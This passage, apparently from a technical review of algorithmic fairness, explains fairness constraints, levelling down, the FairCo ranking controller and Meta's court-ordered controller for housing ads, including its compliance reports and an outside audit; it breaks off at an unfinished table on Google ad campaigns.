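| Reoffending | 0.046 | none | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

The ordinary method still removed most of the violation on the first three datasets, but less than a fifth of it on the reoffending data. The model there was a neural network that was wrong in 21.6 percent of training cases and 35.3 percent of new ones. Even without a limit, its violation in training was only 0.004. The network had probably fitted the training cases so closely that the unfairness barely showed in them, so the multipliers had almost nothing to correct.

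Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose networks that were too large for the task, so the problem would be smaller in a sensibly sized model than the reoffending result suggests. Splitting the data helped on three of the four datasets but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

Under their method, how well a limit holds on new data should in theory depend on the number of limits and the amount of held-out data, not on the size of the model. The possible error grows roughly with the square root of the number of limits, so a guarantee for thousands of subgroups would need far more data. Group cutoffs have an advantage here because there are only a few to estimate. Cruz and Hardt chose their cutoffs on one part of the data and measured the results on another.

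### Equality by making some people worse off

A limit on the gap between groups can hold on new data and still do harm. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods level down because their designers measure only that gap. Suppose a screening program detects 90 percent of cancers in one group and 80 percent in another. The program could close the gap by missing more cancers in the first group.

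Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that helping one group may sometimes require a loss for another, but they object to losses that help nobody. The coin toss in the lending example comes close to such a loss, because it makes decisions about group A less accurate and changes nothing for group B. A real case occurred in the credit-score study, where equalized odds made lending more cautious than equal opportunity did, and people in every racial group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

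Allowing a small gap reduces the damage. In one example from Cruz and Hardt, exact equality requires random decisions, but allowing a gap of 5 percentage points removes that need.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints* instead. In the screening example, the program might have to detect at least 88 percent of cancers in each group. Detecting fewer cancers in the first group would not help the program meet this minimum, although that group's rate could still fall from 90 to 88 percent if that improved the program in some other way.

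A model may also be unable to meet a minimum. In the business-listing task, Cotter and colleagues required the model to find at least 95 percent of true matches in each of 16 countries, along with limits on chain stores and other businesses. Even in training, their model didn't satisfy every limit. The published figure is the largest violation of any limit, so it doesn't show whether the model missed a minimum or exceeded the limit on the accuracy gap.

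Hardt and colleagues had already given a reason to accept some levelling down. Under equalized odds, a lender's profit depends on how well it can predict repayment in the group it understands least, so it has a reason to collect better data on that group. With a single cutoff for everyone, it could ignore a small group and lose little profit. Whether this justifies the harm depends on whether lenders respond and how long they take. Mittelstadt and colleagues' general reply to such justifications is that developers rarely take the measurements needed to support them. This objection is strongest in medicine, where patients bear the harm while the developer improves the model.

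### A controller for rankings

*Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) introduces FairCo, a feedback controller that keeps correcting a ranking as results come in, unlike group cutoffs, which stay fixed once engineers set them.

The first example is a news site that ranks ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles. 51 percent of its readers want only the right-leaning articles, and 49 percent want only the left-leaning ones. Ranking by average popularity puts all the right-leaning articles on top. If the chance that a reader looks at position k is 1/log₂(k + 1), as in the simulations, the right-leaning articles get about 80 percent more *exposure*, though they are only two percentage points more popular.

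FairCo aims to give each group exposure in proportion to its merit, which is the average relevance of its items to readers. For groups G_i and G_j, the gap after τ readers is

$$D_\tau(G_i,G_j) = \frac{\text{average exposure of } G_i}{\text{merit of } G_i} - \frac{\text{average exposure of } G_j}{\text{merit of } G_j}$$

For the next reader x, FairCo sorts the items by

$$\hat R(d \mid x) + K\,(\tau-1)\,\max_i \hat D_{\tau-1}(G_i,G)$$

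Here $\hat R(d \mid x)$ is the estimated relevance of item d, between 0 and 1, and G is the group that d belongs to. The hats mark estimates, and the constant K sets the strength of the correction. The group furthest ahead gets no bonus, and every other group gets one in proportion to its shortfall.

Morik and colleagues call this a proportional controller, but the factor τ − 1 turns the average gap into a running total, so the method is integral control, like the standard multiplier. The ranking can oscillate if K is high and adjusts slowly if K is low. But it responds to the new bonus at once, unlike a policy in training.

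The gap provably shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/τ. Once a group's total shortfall exceeds 1/K, its bonus exceeds 1. Relevance never exceeds 1, so all the group's items then rank above those of the group that is ahead, and the shortfall stops growing. Because the total shortfall stays bounded while the number of readers keeps rising, the average gap per reader shrinks.

In the news example, with K = 0.01 and no initial shortfall, the total can't go much above 100. After 3,000 readers, the average gap is at most about 0.034, compared with 0.38 under ranking by popularity. The proof assumes that the estimates of merit have already settled and that moving a group to the top is enough to reduce its shortfall.

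In simulations with 30 real news articles and artificial readers, FairCo reduced unfairness substantially and made the rankings only slightly less useful. It still worked when the first readers all leaned right, which gave right-leaning articles a head start. A method that solved an optimization problem for every reader needed more computation and did no better. In another test, FairCo ranked 100 films from five studios for simulated users modelled on 10,000 real people's ratings, and again greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss of quality.

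In the film test, Morik and colleagues ran one version of FairCo that equalized exposure and another that equalized *impact*, meaning clicks relative to merit. Controlling impact could make exposure less fair than it was with no control.

FairCo also leaves the order within each group unchanged, because every item in a group gets the same bonus. If one film already gets most of a studio's exposure, it will get most of the extra exposure too. The least-change method for text has the same limitation.

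### What changes when people react

Fixed datasets are good for comparing methods because researchers can test every method on the same people and know how each case turned out. Researchers can also use them to identify bad methods with little effort, because a limit that fails on new records from the same source is unlikely to do better when the population also changes.

However, the recorded outcomes have to be sound. Cruz and Hardt left out the reoffending data that Cotter and colleagues used because other researchers had found serious measurement problems in it. The credit-score study counted default on any account. At a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, 18 percent of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2 percent of new loans went into default. The profit figures are therefore more useful for comparing the limits than for predicting what a bank would earn.

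No fixed dataset includes people's reactions to the limit itself. In the lending example, the lender approves 70 percent of repayers in both groups after lowering group B's cutoff to 50. Suppose group B has 100 repayers, and news of the easier terms attracts 20 more repayers with scores below 50. The lender now approves 70 of group B's 120 repayers, or 58 percent, which is 12 percentage points below group A's rate, although the score and the cutoffs haven't changed.

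A controller like FairCo could respond to such a shift, but its simulated readers don't react either. Although Morik and colleagues suggest that an unfair ranking may drive left-leaning readers away from a news site, new readers in their simulation keep arriving in the same proportions whatever the site shows. Real job candidates and recruiters can change what they do in response to LinkedIn's re-ranking, and advertisers can do the same with Meta's ad controller.

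## How Meta's housing-ad controller works and what its compliance reports show

Much of the public information about Meta's ad controller exists because of a lawsuit.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the company settled with civil rights organizations in 2019 and announced changes to help prevent discrimination in housing, employment and credit ads. Meta no longer lets advertisers target certain ads by gender, age or zip code. But it acknowledges that people's interests and activity can still affect which demographic groups see an ad.

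The U.S. government sued Meta on 21 June 2022, after its housing department investigated the company. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. The court approved a settlement six days later, and the Justice Department's online summary of the case gives the main terms. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act at the time. It also stopped using an audience-selection tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads and agreed to build a new controller, the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

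Meta planned in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) to cover age, gender and estimated race, but the targets it agreed with the government in January 2023 cover only sex and estimated race. That month, in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced the system's launch for U.S. housing ads and a plan to add employment and credit ads over the following year. Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the system applied to all three kinds of ad if advertisers labelled them as such. The compliance reports cover only housing ads because the settlement's targets apply only to those.

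### From impressions to coverage

For each ad, Meta compares two sets of percentages. A group's *delivery ratio* is its share of the ad's impressions. Its *eligible ratio* is its share of the impressions that go to everyone who matches the advertiser's targeting, so a heavy user of Facebook counts for more than an occasional one. If D_g and E_g are these two ratios for group g, then

$$\text{delivery variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |D_g - E_g|$$

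Despite the name, this is not variance in the statistical sense. Take an apartment ad with 10,000 impressions:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 58% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Delivery ratio | 64% | 8% | 17% | 11% |
| Difference, in points | +6 | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The differences add up to 12 points when we ignore their signs, and half of that is the delivery variance, 6 percent. We halve the sum to avoid double counting, because moving one impression from an overserved group to an underserved one reduces both groups' gaps. Meta would have to move 600 impressions to match the eligible mix exactly.

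*Coverage* is the share of ads whose delivery variance is at or below a threshold. The settlement uses thresholds of 10 and 5 percent, so the apartment ad counts toward coverage at 10 percent but not at 5. Each threshold has one coverage target for sex and another for race. These four targets apply to ads with at least 300 impressions, and a stricter set of four applies to ads with more than 1,000.

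### How the controller changes a bid

When a user is about to reach a space for an ad, the candidate ads compete in an auction. Timmaraju and colleagues write an ad's total bid as

$$\text{total bid} = m \times \text{advertiser bid} + \text{quality bid}$$

The advertiser bid is what the impression is worth to the advertiser, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience. The controller sets the multiplier m, where m = 1 means no adjustment.

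Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 4 and a quality bid of 1, and the highest rival bid is 9. The housing ad needs a multiplier m of (9 − 1)/4 = 2 to match it. Meta's engineers calculated this figure for many past auctions and set the upward multiplier at the 40th percentile, so raising a bid moves the ad to the top in about 40 percent of auctions. They chose the downward multiplier in a similar way, but it moves the ad to the bottom in about 85 percent of auctions, so the controller can withhold an impression more reliably than it can deliver one.

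One controller handles gender and another handles race. Each receives an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes the user's behaviour, and the sign of each relevant gap. For example, the gender controller's input shows whether the ad underserves or overserves women, but not by how much. Neither controller receives the user's gender or race.

Each controller then votes to raise the bid or leave it alone, and a tie leaves the bid unchanged. Timmaraju and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the controller with larger gaps, but equal votes worked best.

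The engineers tested one version that could only raise bids and another that could also lower them. The second version replaces "no adjustment" with a cut. Suppose an ad underserves both women and Black users, and the two controllers infer every user's group correctly. Both controllers call for a higher bid for a Black woman. For a Black man or a white woman, only one does, so the combined result is no adjustment, which becomes a cut. As the paper describes it, this version would therefore lower the ad's chance of reaching Black men even though Black users are underserved. The measured gaps for race and gender could both still close, because each extra impression for a Black woman counts towards both. Kearns and colleagues found that fairness limits that treat each attribute separately leave room for this kind of result.

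### Training on noisy totals

Meta doesn't store users' race. It estimates racial totals with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census statistics to calculate how likely a person with a given surname and zip code is to belong to each racial group. For the compliance figures, Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group is above 50 percent.

Once the system has a batch of impressions for an ad, it estimates the batch's totals and adds random noise to them. This technique, *differential privacy*, makes it hard to learn anything about one person from the totals. The system then adds the noisy totals to the ad's running count.

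Errors in different batches partly cancel. Suppose each batch has 100 impressions and the noise in a group's count has a standard deviation of 10. After one batch, the noise is 10 percent of the ad's impressions. After 25 batches, its standard deviation is 10 × √25 = 50, or 2 percent of 2,500 impressions. Adding noise once to the full count would keep the standard deviation at 10, or 0.4 percent, but the controller has to use the counts while the ad is still running.

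The engineers trained each controller on simulated auctions in which bids changed at random. The reward for a batch was the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved groups, plus noise. For example, if women were underserved and received 60 of 100 impressions, the reward before noise was 60 − 40 = 20.

The network had to estimate each impression's contribution from such totals. It predicted a value for every user in the batch, and training adjusted it until the predictions added up to roughly the batch's reward. The engineers also added a copy of each batch with all the signs reversed, so that each group was underserved equally often in the training data.

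To predict these totals well, the network has to learn which embeddings are more common among women or among Black users. Meta built the embeddings without features that directly contain or derive from protected characteristics, so the controller works only to the extent that the remaining data still carry information about gender and race.

### Full correction until the sign changes

This reward counts an impression for a woman as 1 whether women are 20 points below their eligible share or only 0.2. The controller's input also omits the size of the gap, and its multipliers are fixed, so it corrects a tiny gap as strongly as a large one. Control engineers call this *relay control*. It tends to *hunt*, or swing back and forth around its target, because the controller keeps correcting at full strength until a new measurement shows that the gap has changed sign.

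Suppose women should receive half of an ad's impressions. After every 100 impressions, the controller gets an exact count. It gives women 70 of the next 100 if their share so far is below half, and 30 if it is above.

| Impressions so far | Shown to women | Half of the total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 500 | −50 |
| 1,100 | 520 | 550 | −30 |
| 1,200 | 590 | 600 | −10 |
| 1,300 | 660 | 650 | +10 |
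| 1,400 | 690 | 700 | −10 |
| 1,500 | 760 | 750 | +10 |

From then on, the difference alternates between 10 too many and 10 too few. If each count arrives one batch late, the difference swings between 30 too many and 30 too few.

This alternation would barely show in the compliance figures. A swing of 10 impressions is 0.7 percent of the total after 1,400 impressions and only 0.1 percent after 10,000, so the ad's delivery variance shrinks even though the batches still alternate between 70 and 30 percent women. The real pattern would be less regular, because noise in the counts sometimes reverses the sign of the measured gap when an ad is close to its target.

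Training doesn't discourage hunting either. Timmaraju and colleagues treat each decision as having no effect on later ones, so the controller learns to do as well as possible in the current batch. Having to reverse an excessive correction in a later batch doesn't reduce its reward.

No published data show whether Meta's controller oscillates around its target. The paper plots the progress of its online test by day, but each point combines many ads, so opposite swings in different ads could cancel. The reviewer's calculations use each ad's totals for a whole reporting period, which don't show changes within the period. Detecting oscillation would require repeated measurements of individual ads over time.

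### Simulated and online tests

Timmaraju and colleagues measured success by the fall in *non-conforming* ads, meaning ads with a delivery variance above 10 percent. They counted only ads with at least 300 impressions. The simulator replayed logged auctions with adjusted bids, and the online test compared randomly assigned segments of real ads for two weeks.

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, online | Race, simulated | Race, online |
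|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84.08% | 53.77% | 50.79% | 30.45% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92.25% | 76.36% | 67.68% | 53.95% |

The better version removed about three quarters of the failures for gender and just over half of those for race. If 20 percent of ads had been above the threshold for gender without the controller, about 4.7 percent would still be above it with this version. The paper gives the reductions but not the starting shares, so readers can't calculate the actual coverage.

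Both versions did worse online, which the engineers attribute to the live system's added overhead and to differences between simulated and real auctions. The number of failures fell sharply in the first few days, then more slowly, and usually settled after about two weeks. If the figures cover the whole test, the online results include days when the controller was still adjusting.

Race was harder to correct than gender in every test, probably because the race controller must balance four groups using estimated labels, while the gender controller balances only two. The larger benefit from allowing cuts is consistent with the multipliers, since a cut almost always works and a raise usually doesn't. But cuts can also close a gap by reducing delivery to the better-served group without increasing it for the others.

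The randomized comparison is good evidence that the controller reduced the measured gap, because both groups of ads ran at the same time on the same platform. But Meta carried out the test itself, and the paper doesn't specify which version of the controller Meta later used for all housing ads.

### Coverage in five reporting periods

Under the settlement, Meta reported its coverage every four months and an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the figures. Meta proposed Guidehouse and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) was the first of five reports with that title. The table shows required coverage followed by achieved coverage, in percent, for ads with at least 300 impressions.

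| Period | Sex, 10% threshold | Sex, 5% threshold | Race, 10% threshold | Race, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Apr 2023 | 80.6 / 87.6 | 68.5 / 78.1 | 69.7 / 75.6 | 48.5 / 52.1 |
| May–Aug 2023 | 84.8 / 93.5 | 73.4 / 86.7 | 74.0 / 80.1 | 52.6 / 57.6 |
| Sep–Dec 2023 | 90.2 / 93.8 | 78.3 / 83.8 | 80.1 / 81.3 | 56.8 / 58.8 |
| Jan–Apr 2024 | 90.2 / 94.2 | 78.3 / 84.2 | 80.1 / 81.4 | 56.8 / 59.5 |
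| May–Aug 2024 | 90.2 / 93.7 | 78.3 / 86.3 | 80.1 / 83.8 | 56.8 / 64.0 |

Meta met every target in every period, including the stricter ones for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The targets rose in stages until the end of 2023, when the margins for race were narrow. In the last four months of that year, race coverage at the 10 percent threshold was 1.2 percentage points above the requirement.

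Even in the best period for race, 36 percent of these ads were above the 5 percent threshold and 16 percent were above the 10 percent threshold. Larger ads did somewhat better. In Guidehouse's fifth report, 85.5 percent of ads with more than 1,000 impressions were within the 10 percent threshold for race, compared with a target of 81.0 percent. The controller has more batches in which to correct early errors when an ad is larger, and the counts are relatively less noisy.

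These figures show how close Meta came to its targets. The tables have no comparison group without the controller, so they can't show how much of the improvement during 2023 came from the controller and how much from changes in the ads or the audience.

### What Guidehouse could check

Guidehouse recalculated delivery variance and coverage from totals for each ad, and its results matched Meta's to the decimal in all 40 comparisons. This confirms Meta's calculations from those totals but not the totals themselves, because Meta supplied them and Guidehouse had no data on individual users.

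To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created synthetic users and ads and ran them through Meta's process. In one of these steps, Meta estimates the mix of users eligible for an ad from a sample, because it doesn't keep a list of everyone eligible. Guidehouse's second report found no bias in the samples. For example, 54.43 percent of the synthetic eligible users were women, compared with an average of 54.41 percent in Meta's samples.

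An unbiased sample can still give the wrong coverage. In the same test, 39.2 percent of the synthetic ads were within 5 percent for race when Guidehouse used the full eligible audience, compared with 43.6 percent when it used Meta's samples. This 4.4-point difference is larger than Meta's real margin of 2.0 points on this measure at the end of 2023. Meta may still have met the real target, because the size of the difference depends on how many ads are close to the threshold, and that may be different for real ads. Guidehouse considered the sample size reasonable.

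While investigating the results of the synthetic tests, Meta found that a software fault was making samples too small. According to Guidehouse's third report, about one sample in ten from late November to the end of December 2023 had fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse considered 385 users enough because the sampling error would then be at most about 5 points, with 95 percent confidence. For an ad that ran for a single day, an error of that size would be as large as the stricter threshold. Guidehouse estimated that samples of fewer than 385 users could have inflated coverage by less than Meta's margin on every target. Meta fixed the fault in January 2024.

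Privacy noise had a larger effect on individual ads. For its first report, Guidehouse had Meta process the same synthetic data 30 times. One ad's delivery variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 percent across the runs, although its impressions never changed. On average, noise made Meta's results look worse, reducing coverage at the 5 percent threshold from 54.2 to 32.9 percent. This happens because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, so any error makes an ad that exactly matches its eligible mix look less balanced.

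Noise can also make Meta's compliance look better than it is. If many ads are just above a threshold, random errors can move more ads from above it to below it than the reverse. The fifth report found more ads just below the thresholds than just above them, which ruled this out for that period. Meta also replaces negative noisy counts with zero, which can reduce the measured variance of ads with few impressions. Guidehouse judged this reasonable.

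In its fourth report, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out of its figures some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as employment or credit ads, although the controller did process them. When Guidehouse added them back, Meta still met every target. The figures also leave out some impressions for which Meta can't determine the user's sex or zip code, or for which the zip code or audience is too small. Guidehouse concluded that these omissions did not affect compliance.

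The compliance reports give fairly strong evidence that Meta calculated the agreed measure correctly and met the agreed targets, but much less evidence that the measure is accurate for race. Tests with synthetic users can check whether Meta applied the surname and zip-code method as intended, but not how often the method assigns real Facebook users to the wrong group. Coverage also changed when Guidehouse varied the 50 percent cutoff, though Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because that cutoff is common in research, industry and regulation.

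### Since the end of court oversight

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that the court would oversee the settlement until 27 June 2026. No compliance report for any period after August 2024 appears to be public. If the four-month schedule continued, five more full periods ended before the oversight ended. The department last updated its case summary, which lists the five reports, on 21 January 2025, and its *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* page on 24 January 2025.

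Meta still restricted the targeting of housing ads shortly before the oversight ended. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a page for developers updated in May 2026, requires advertisers to label these ads and doesn't let them choose an audience by gender. A copy of a Meta help page saved in September by ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such pages, still refers to rejected housing ads and special ad categories. But Meta could keep these rules for advertisers without running the controller. There appears to be no public information about whether the controller has continued to adjust bids since 27 June 2026, or about its coverage if it has.

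## What an outside audit of Meta's controller found

Guidehouse checked Meta's calculations using totals that Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues tested the controller by buying ads, using only tools that any advertiser has. They also worked out how much leeway the settlement's terms give Meta.

### What the settlement allows

Repeat showings can hide an imbalance. In the team's extreme example, an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the delivery variance for gender is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the ad. The team recommends counting the people an ad reaches rather than the times it is shown.

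The baseline can also preserve an existing imbalance, because the eligible ratio depends on how many ads of any kind each group saw in the previous 30 days. Suppose equal numbers of men and women match an advertiser's targeting, but women received only 40 percent of those earlier impressions. If women also receive 40 percent of a housing ad's impressions, the ad has no variance.

The team used about 33,000 political ads that ran in the United States in 2024, each with at least 300 impressions, to estimate how much a company could leave uncorrected by exempting its largest ads. A few very large ads accounted for most of the 1.3 billion impressions. The table shows how many impressions would escape correction if a company exempted as many ads as it could while still meeting the race targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

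| Share of ads exempted | Impressions uncorrected, largest ads exempted | Impressions uncorrected, random ads exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (10% threshold) | 78.9% | 19% |
| 39% (5% threshold) | 90.3% | 39% |

These figures show what the terms permit and are not evidence that Meta exempted its largest advertisers. They are also based on the assumption that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, which the team considers consistent with Meta's published data.

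A company could probably exempt less than 19 percent. That figure assumes that the controller brings every other ad within the threshold. If it succeeded with 90 percent of them and every exempted ad missed, the company could exempt only 10 percent, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The gender target is also stricter, since at most 8.3 percent of the larger ads may miss it at the 10 percent threshold. A company could therefore exempt 19 percent only if more than half of the exempted ads met the gender threshold without the controller.

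Guidehouse already receives each ad's impressions, so it could check whether the ads that miss the thresholds are unusually large. Imana and colleagues recommend this check, along with separate coverage targets for ads of different sizes.

### Thirty-six pairs of ads

To measure the controller's effect, the team ran two copies of each ad and labelled one as a housing ad, which switched the controller on. They used ads for things other than housing because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so those couldn't be run without the controller.

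The team tested six ads. It expected one, for a hair product, to go mostly to Black women and another, about golf, to go mostly to white men. Two others were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product. The team tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, for a total of 36 pairs. Each copy had a budget of 20 dollars and ran for 24 hours. The copies received about 1,500 impressions on average, well above the settlement's minimum of 300.

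The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and gender. Each list had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their media market, a region that shares local television stations. For the race tests, the team took Black voters from some markets and white voters from others, so it could tell the viewer's race from the location of each impression.

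Two copies of an ad aimed at the same people would have bid against each other, so each copy had its own randomly drawn list of people. Competition from other advertisers could therefore differ between the two copies in a pair. These differences should partly cancel over 36 pairs, but they could easily affect a single pair.

### How much the mix of viewers changed

Without the controller, racial variance was above 10 percent in all 18 race pairs. With it, variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 uncorrected ads.

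These results depend on an estimate of the eligible ratio, because only Meta has the impression records needed to calculate the real one. The team used the average audience of all the ads that ran with the controller, which was 42 percent Black and 55 percent women. Some of the low measured variance comes from this method, because it compares the controlled ads with their own average. If the controller had moved every ad's audience to 42 percent Black when the correct figure was 50 percent, the measured variance would have been zero and the true variance 8 percent.

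A second estimate in the same paper makes an error of that size less likely. When an advertiser uploads a list, Meta reports roughly how many people on it have accounts. By that count, 43 percent of the people with accounts were Black and 55 percent were women. With only two racial groups, a one-point change in the eligible ratio changes an ad's variance by at most one point.

The second estimate counts people, though, while the real ratio counts impressions. If the Black users on the lists saw 20 percent more ads than the white users, the eligible ratio would be

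$$\frac{0.43 \times 1.2}{0.43 \times 1.2 + 0.57} \approx 0.475$$

The hair-product ad shows that this would change the conclusion little. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of the ad's impressions without the controller and 43 to 44 percent with it. Against a baseline of 47.5 percent, the ad's variance would still fall from at least 12.5 percent to at most 4.5 percent. The change in the ad's audience doesn't depend on any estimate of the eligible ratio.

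The audit also fills a gap in the compliance reports, which could not test Meta's estimates of race on real users. Imana and colleagues took race from voter records, so their results are evidence that the controller changes delivery by actual race. One weakness is that race and location coincided in their audiences. Earlier audits repeated each test with the regions swapped, but this team skipped that step, partly to save money and partly because the swap had made little difference before.

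The design also assumes that the housing label changes nothing except the controller. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) warns that every choice in setting up a campaign can affect who sees the ad. The team used the same audience settings for both copies, but any other effect of the label on delivery would look like an effect of the controller.

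### Ads labelled as employment or credit

Meta (2023) set the same goal for employment and credit ads, which it added voluntarily, as for housing ads.

Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad again with employment and credit labels, testing each label on three audiences. With these labels, 55 to 60 percent of impressions went to Black users, compared with 60 to 65 percent with no label and 43 to 44 percent with the housing label. The variance from the team's estimated baseline stayed above 10 percent. The shift of about 5 points brought the audience closer to the eligible mix but was much smaller than the shift with the housing label.

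The team concludes that Meta holds employment and credit ads to a looser standard, which is plausible because no public target applies to them. But the test lasted a day and covered one strongly skewed ad, for a product that was neither a job nor a loan. It shows that the housing, employment and credit labels can have very different effects, but it doesn't show how Meta treats typical job ads. The result also makes the main experiment more convincing, because if being in a special ad category were enough to change an ad's audience, the employment and credit labels should have changed it as much as the housing label did.

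### Fewer people for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the ads with the controller reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average and cost 12.02 percent more per person reached. These two figures measure nearly the same thing. If both copies cost 20 dollars and one reaches 9.82 percent fewer people, it costs 1/0.9018 times as much per person, or about 11 percent more. Averaging the increases pair by pair can give a slightly higher figure.

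An ad can reach fewer people because it gets fewer impressions or because more of its impressions go to people who have already seen it. Imana and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to impressions becoming scarcer and more expensive. The compliance reports could not show the higher prices because Guidehouse receives no information on what advertisers pay.

The one-day test may overstate the cost for longer campaigns. The team noticed that the controller took a few hours to have an effect, so it had to make up for the early impressions. Suppose the target for an ad is 43 percent Black impressions, and the first 500 of its 1,500 impressions are 62 percent Black. The other 1,000 then have to be 33.5 percent Black. If the ad ran for a week and had 10,500 impressions, the remaining 10,000 would need to be about 42 percent Black, a much smaller correction per impression.

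The cost also depends on how skewed an ad would have been without correction. The team chose ads that were likely to be skewed, and ordinary apartment ads may need less correction. The finding that the controller made these ads more expensive is fairly solid, because most pairs differed in the same direction and chance differences between audiences should not consistently favour one side, but the figures of 10 and 12 percent are not good estimates for housing ads in general.

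### Who lost when the gap closed

The team checked the six hair-product pairs for levelling down. In four of them, both groups lost exposure when the controller was on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. After publication, the team corrected an error in the figures for men, but the correction did not change its conclusions.

Three of the four pairs in which both groups lost were gender pairs. But the controller corrects for both race and gender in every ad, so the race correction may have caused some of these losses, which weakens the evidence that the controller levels down by gender. Correcting the hair-product ad's large racial skew would have made the ad more expensive, and on a fixed budget both men and women could then see it less. Both groups lost in one of the three race pairs. The experiment shows that levelling down can happen, but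 it had too few pairs to show how often.

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) used simulations in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* to find when levelling down is profitable. In their model, a platform earns α if a user clicks on an important ad, such as one for a job, and β if it shows something else in the same space. The platform therefore shows the important ad to users whose probability p of clicking on it satisfies αp > β.

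In one set of simulations, men and women are equally likely to click, but other advertisers pay more to reach women, so β is higher for women. If the platform must show the ad to equal shares of men and women, every man who sees it has to be matched by a woman. The platform then shows the ad only to users for whom

$$p > \frac{\beta_{\text{men}} + \beta_{\text{women}}}{2\alpha}$$

With their settings of α = 0.2 and β = 0.03 for men, the model gives the following shares of users who see the ad:

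| β for women | Men, no limit | Women, no limit | Each group, equal shares | Each group, equal shares and same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.10 | 9.0% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.40 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

When β for women is 0.10, equal shares help women but hurt men, and the total number of viewers falls. When β for women is 0.40, the platform's best way to comply is to show the ad to nobody, which hurts men without helping women.

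The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which is to require as many impressions as there would have been without the fairness limit. The platform can then no longer close the gap by withholding the ad, so it has to give up some more profitable ads instead. Baumann and colleagues warn that a real platform could still pass this cost on to advertisers unless regulators prevented it. In their model, each person sees the ad at most once. On Facebook, Meta could meet a minimum number of impressions by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people, so the minimum would have to apply to the number of people reached.

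The platform's cost also depends on the fairness measure. In another set of simulations, women were much less likely than men to click, and other advertisers paid the same to reach either group. Showing the ad to equal shares of women and men cost the platform about 4 percent of its earnings from the ad spaces concerned. Showing it to equal shares of the women and men who would have clicked cost only about 0.01 percent. The settlement's target is closer to the more expensive measure, which gives Meta more reason to look for savings. But the cheaper measure may not suit housing ads, because it would leave most women without the ad if few of them were likely to click.

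The simulations leave out how a real auction sets prices and assume that all women's ad spaces cost the same. They are therefore better evidence of why levelling down happens than of how common it is on Meta.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler way to balance an ad's audience. They split the 20 dollars into four 5-dollar campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single 20-dollar campaign that used the controller, again in 36 experiments with the same six ads.

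In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. A more balanced audience therefore does not have to cost as much as it does with the controller. One possible reason is that the controller corrects small gaps as strongly as large ones, while each split campaign can look for the cheapest suitable viewers in its own group.

Splitting also gives each combination of race and gender its own budget, so Meta's system can't balance race and gender separately at the expense of Black men. But it still chooses which Black men see the ad.

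The comparison does not show that equal budgets would meet the settlement's targets. If 1,000 impressions cost 12 dollars for women and 10 dollars for men, spending 10 dollars on each group buys about 833 impressions for women and 1,000 for men, so women get 45 percent of the total. Even an equal split of impressions would be 7 points away from an eligible ratio of 43 percent Black, which is within the 10 percent threshold but not the 5 percent one. A system that met the targets would have to set the budgets by the eligible ratio and adjust them as prices changed.

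A landlord can't do this, because Meta bars demographic targeting for housing ads and advertisers rarely know the race of their audience. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could do it for advertisers, using the same estimates of race that the controller uses. Meta already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically.

### People without a demographic label

Budget splitting has a further problem when a platform doesn't know which group some users belong to. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) studied this with a state government agency that used Google search ads to promote a website for small-business owners. Google labels users male, female or unknown, and an advertiser can't target the unknown group by itself. Separate campaigns for men and women therefore leave out everyone labeled unknown. According to earlier research, these people are more likely to be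 poor or non-binary.

The researchers worked around this with two alternating pairs of campaigns. In one pair, one campaign targeted women and the other targeted men plus unknown users. In the other pair, one targeted men and the other targeted women plus unknown users. The budgets for men and women were equal. The researchers ran the new campaigns for six weeks and compared them with 31 weeks of the agency's original ads. The table gives men's share among users with a male or female label.

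| Google's instruction and the measure | Original ads | Men only and women only | With unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
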